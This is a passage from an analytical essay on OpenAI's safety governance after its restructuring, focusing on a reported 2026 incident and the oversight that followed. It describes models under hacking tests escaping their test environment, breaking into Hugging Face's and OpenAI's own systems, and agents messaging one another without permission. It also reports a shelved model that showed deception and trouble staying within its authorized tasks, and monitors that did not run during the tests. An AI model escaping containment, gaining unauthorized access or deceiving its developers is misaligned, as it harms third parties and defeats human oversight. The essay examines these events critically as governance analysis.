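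The attorneys general are the closest thing to an outside check in the new structure, but the California agreement equips them better to review corporate changes than model releases. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the agreement sets up no regular meetings with the SSC itself. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require advance notice, such as a change of control. The company must write and publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, but no term requires an independent audit of its safety claims. The attorneys general might obtain more through their general authority over charities, and Not For Private Gain urged them to require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached its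 important decisions.

The kind of audit Adler supports would fill much of this gap without replacing the committee. Auditors could check whether the company had tested a model as it claimed, and tell the SSC what management had missed or left out. They could not halt a release, as the SSC can. If the company chooses and pays the auditors, they might also be lenient so that it hires them again. Public reports from the committee would at least make it easier to notice if either check had stopped working.

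### Whitmer's assessment

The deal's terms support Whitmer's assessment. He told 80,000 Hours that the deal was certainly better than the December plan, but harder to call great compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and easy to call "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

Whitmer most regretted a change that had little to do with the SSC, calling it a "poignant loss". Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's license did not cover it. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. This change also falls within Adler's concern in the spring about whom the people in charge of AGI would answer to. The nonprofit can stop the company from releasing an AGI that it considers unsafe. If the system is safe enough to release,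 the company's directors decide what to charge for it and who gets it first, and they may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns when making those decisions.

He was more hopeful about the SSC. He said it was "certainly not crazy" to think its four members were quite a good team, although they would need courage to block a product worth billions of dollars. He wanted OpenAI to hire management for the committee, appoint more independent directors who understood AI safety, and be as open as possible about how it was serving the mission. The deadline for adding the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board was October 28, 2026. Three months earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026) treats this incident as the most significant test of the new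 arrangements so far.

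## Whether the nonprofit's oversight has worked in practice

In November 2025, Zico Kolter would not say whether the SSC had ever delayed a model. Six months later, testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript cited in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of the restructuring agreements. He said the committee had also held models up on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

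This is the best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers, since a committee that approved whatever it received would have no reason to keep asking for data. But nobody outside OpenAI knows when the two requests came or what prompted them. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both requests could predate the recapitalization. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the delays were too minor to argue about. A formal request could mean a week's delay for a minor model or three months' delay for the company's main product.

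Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considers this a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. But the question was about research staff, and the campaign agrees that the nonprofit isn't meant to do safety research itself. Taylor could have answered this way while believing that the SSC supervises the company.

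The nonprofit's hiring is stronger evidence than his choice of words. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and the ones it has announced work on grants and general operations. They include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads funding for "AI resilience", and Jacob Trefethen, who leads funding for life sciences. In September it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The company may be lending the SSC some of its own employees under a support agreement that OpenAI has not published.

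Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict is little evidence of how well the SSC does its job.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment. They gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company was using only internally.

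OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with dates from Not For Private Gain. "Agents" are copies of the models, each working on its own task.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent posting messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
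| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | They opened a security incident, fixed the faults they knew of and resumed the tests |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led them to the agents, and then to the attack on Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests and notified Hugging Face |

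By OpenAI's timeline, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, eight days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI made the connection only after this announcement, while OpenAI credits its own security alert of July 19. Both can be true, and either way OpenAI learned of its models' role after the attack was public.

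As far as OpenAI has described them, the people who made these decisions were researchers, security responders and the managers in charge of the response. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether the SSC played any part, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures. The May warning was unclear even to the managers handling the July 5 incident, so it seems unlikely that four part-time directors understood it sooner. But one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests there were earlier incidents the directors could have been told about.

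The campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty because of this and other incidents, but that is hard to establish from public information. The duty governs what directors may consider when they decide a safety question, and no evidence has emerged that any director decided to continue the tests, for money or any other reason. Misjudging an alert, as a responder might, does not amount to putting shareholders first. The directors could have followed the duty faithfully and still failed to prevent the incident, because people several levels below them made the important decisions.

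The incident is better evidence of weak supervision. OpenAI runs automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledges that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Even without following individual alerts, the SSC could have asked whether OpenAI monitored its most dangerous tests and why the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling risky models, was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year, but in September 2026 the April 2025 version was still current. That version does not mention the SSC's power to require safety measures or that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a PBC.

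The old structure may not have done better. The nonprofit's directors were mostly part-time before the recapitalization too, and they probably would not have heard about an odd message in a test log. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious. The incident shows that formal authority over safety was of little use while the people holding it had no reliable way to learn what was happening, but it does not show that the restructuring made OpenAI less safe.

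### Adler's essay and the outside investigation

The Roots of Progress Institute lists an essay by Adler on the incident, titled "OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered". In the title, he criticizes the investigation as well as the hacking, which is consistent with his earlier demand that OpenAI publish evidence for its claims about ChatGPT and mental health.

OpenAI did publish a good deal about the incident. On August 26 it released a technical report and a long summary, in which it quoted the models' reasoning, admitted that a team had seen warning signs in May, and called the incident a "warning shot". It also said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, published a separate report the same day. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. By September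 it had concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models' misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven the intrusion. The SSC is responsible for both safety and security, so the incident fell within its remit under either description.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests when it found the agents communicating, and why it had not preserved about 10% of the activity logs. He also asked why the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI says the managers involved did not understand what the communication meant. That explains why they did not stop the tests, but not why the information had failed to reach them.

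OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The same article described an earlier episode involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently not disclosed. Researchers thought OpenAI employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. If the researchers were right, the SSC should have heard about that incident too.

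Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the review to a plane crash investigation whose scope the aircraft manufacturer had limited. Kahn concluded that a regulator should be able to compel AI companies to hand over evidence. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, likewise found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. Wildeford's comparison is a little hard on OpenAI, which invited outsiders in when it could have kept the incident private. But such a review depends on the company's goodwill, which is why Adler wants verification that even people who distrust its leaders could rely on.

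The restructuring agreements entitle the nonprofit to information and resources from the company, so the SSC did not have to depend on goodwill. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. If the committee did so, it may have seen much more than METR and Redwood did, and the limits on them would matter less for oversight than for public trust. Or the committee may have accepted those limits without knowing more than the two groups did. OpenAI could settle this by saying what the committee reviewed and whether it asked for a wider inquiry.

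Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, also wanted more disclosure. She told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI should share "far more details" and called for greater visibility into how AI companies use their own systems internally. Members of Congress have asked for more information too, but in a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that key questions from his August 10 letter remained unanswered.

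Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the firings to METR or to the incident.

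Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and a company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets. The three warned in a joint letter that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also said current employees were afraid to speak up. That matters for the nonprofit because the SSC relies on those employees to bring it bad news.

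### Who decided on the pauses

After the incident, OpenAI stopped some training and testing until it could meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

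A second pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

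OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

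These decisions count against the most pessimistic reading of Adler's argument about competition. He expects a company under pressure to shorten its safety work, but OpenAI delayed training and shelved a planned release while its rivals kept working. The delays may have set it back considerably. However, the pauses followed containment failures, and the first came after a public embarrassment, when caution also had commercial advantages. The shelved release is harder to explain that way, since the problems turned up in internal tests.

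Management probably made these decisions. The August announcement describes them as the company's own. The Preparedness Framework assigns an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Jain, who explained the shelved release, works for the company. The SSC could still have pressed for a delay in private and let the company announce it. Kolter's testimony doesn't cover this because he gave it in May, before any of these events.

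The distinction matters even if every decision was good. The nonprofit is there to protect the mission when management's judgment fails, and careful managers can be replaced or change their minds. The two pauses affected training and internal testing, but it is legally unclear whether the SSC can stop anything except releases. If it can't, the GPT-6.1 decision is the only one of the three it could have imposed.

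OpenAI's November safeguards address several of the failures in July. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have access to tools. These are substantial improvements, and the reviews could give the SSC regular chances to intervene before a model is ready for sale. That depends on whether the company must bring the results to the committee, and how early.

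### The October deadlines and a stock market listing

In September 2026, OpenAI had still not named the second nonprofit-only director it needed by October 28. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on July 21, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, but both joined the company's board as well as the nonprofit's, so neither filled that seat. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

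A second independent director would help only a little. If OpenAI recruited someone new, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would still sit on the company's board. The July appointments also raised the number of votes needed to fire the chief executive, which under the 2025 bylaws takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Their number had fallen from seven to six before Vélez and Vince joined, so four votes would have been enough. Now there are eight, and six votes are needed.

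The company's first public progress report was due at about the same time, and OpenAI had not published it as of September. Not For Private Gain asked for details that would answer many of the questions about the SSC, including when it had required safety measures or delayed a model, how it learned of incidents, and what money and staff it had. The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could presumably comply by writing at length about the nonprofit's grants and very little about oversight. For that reason, the report's contents matter more than its publication date.

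OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing of ordinary shares would leave the nonprofit's Class N powers intact unless the nonprofit agreed to weaken them. The overlap between the two boards undermines this protection. If the company's directors decided that a listing required weaker Class N powers, nearly the same people would decide for the nonprofit whether to agree.

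A listing would probably reduce the nonprofit's share of the ordinary votes as well, and earlier fundraising may already have done so. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought newly issued shares, the nonprofit's 26% became

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%.

Under the earlier assumptions, investors who wanted to remove a director over the nonprofit's objection would then need about 86% of the remaining votes, down from 90%. That threshold is still hard to reach, though each new sale of shares would lower it slightly.

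The SSC's approval right is harder to assess because it rests on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the Class N powers would survive a listing. A listing might make the right easier to assess, since companies selling shares to the public in the United States have to disclose their governance arrangements and usually file their important contracts. Investors would want to know how easily a committee of the nonprofit could hold back the company's most valuable product.
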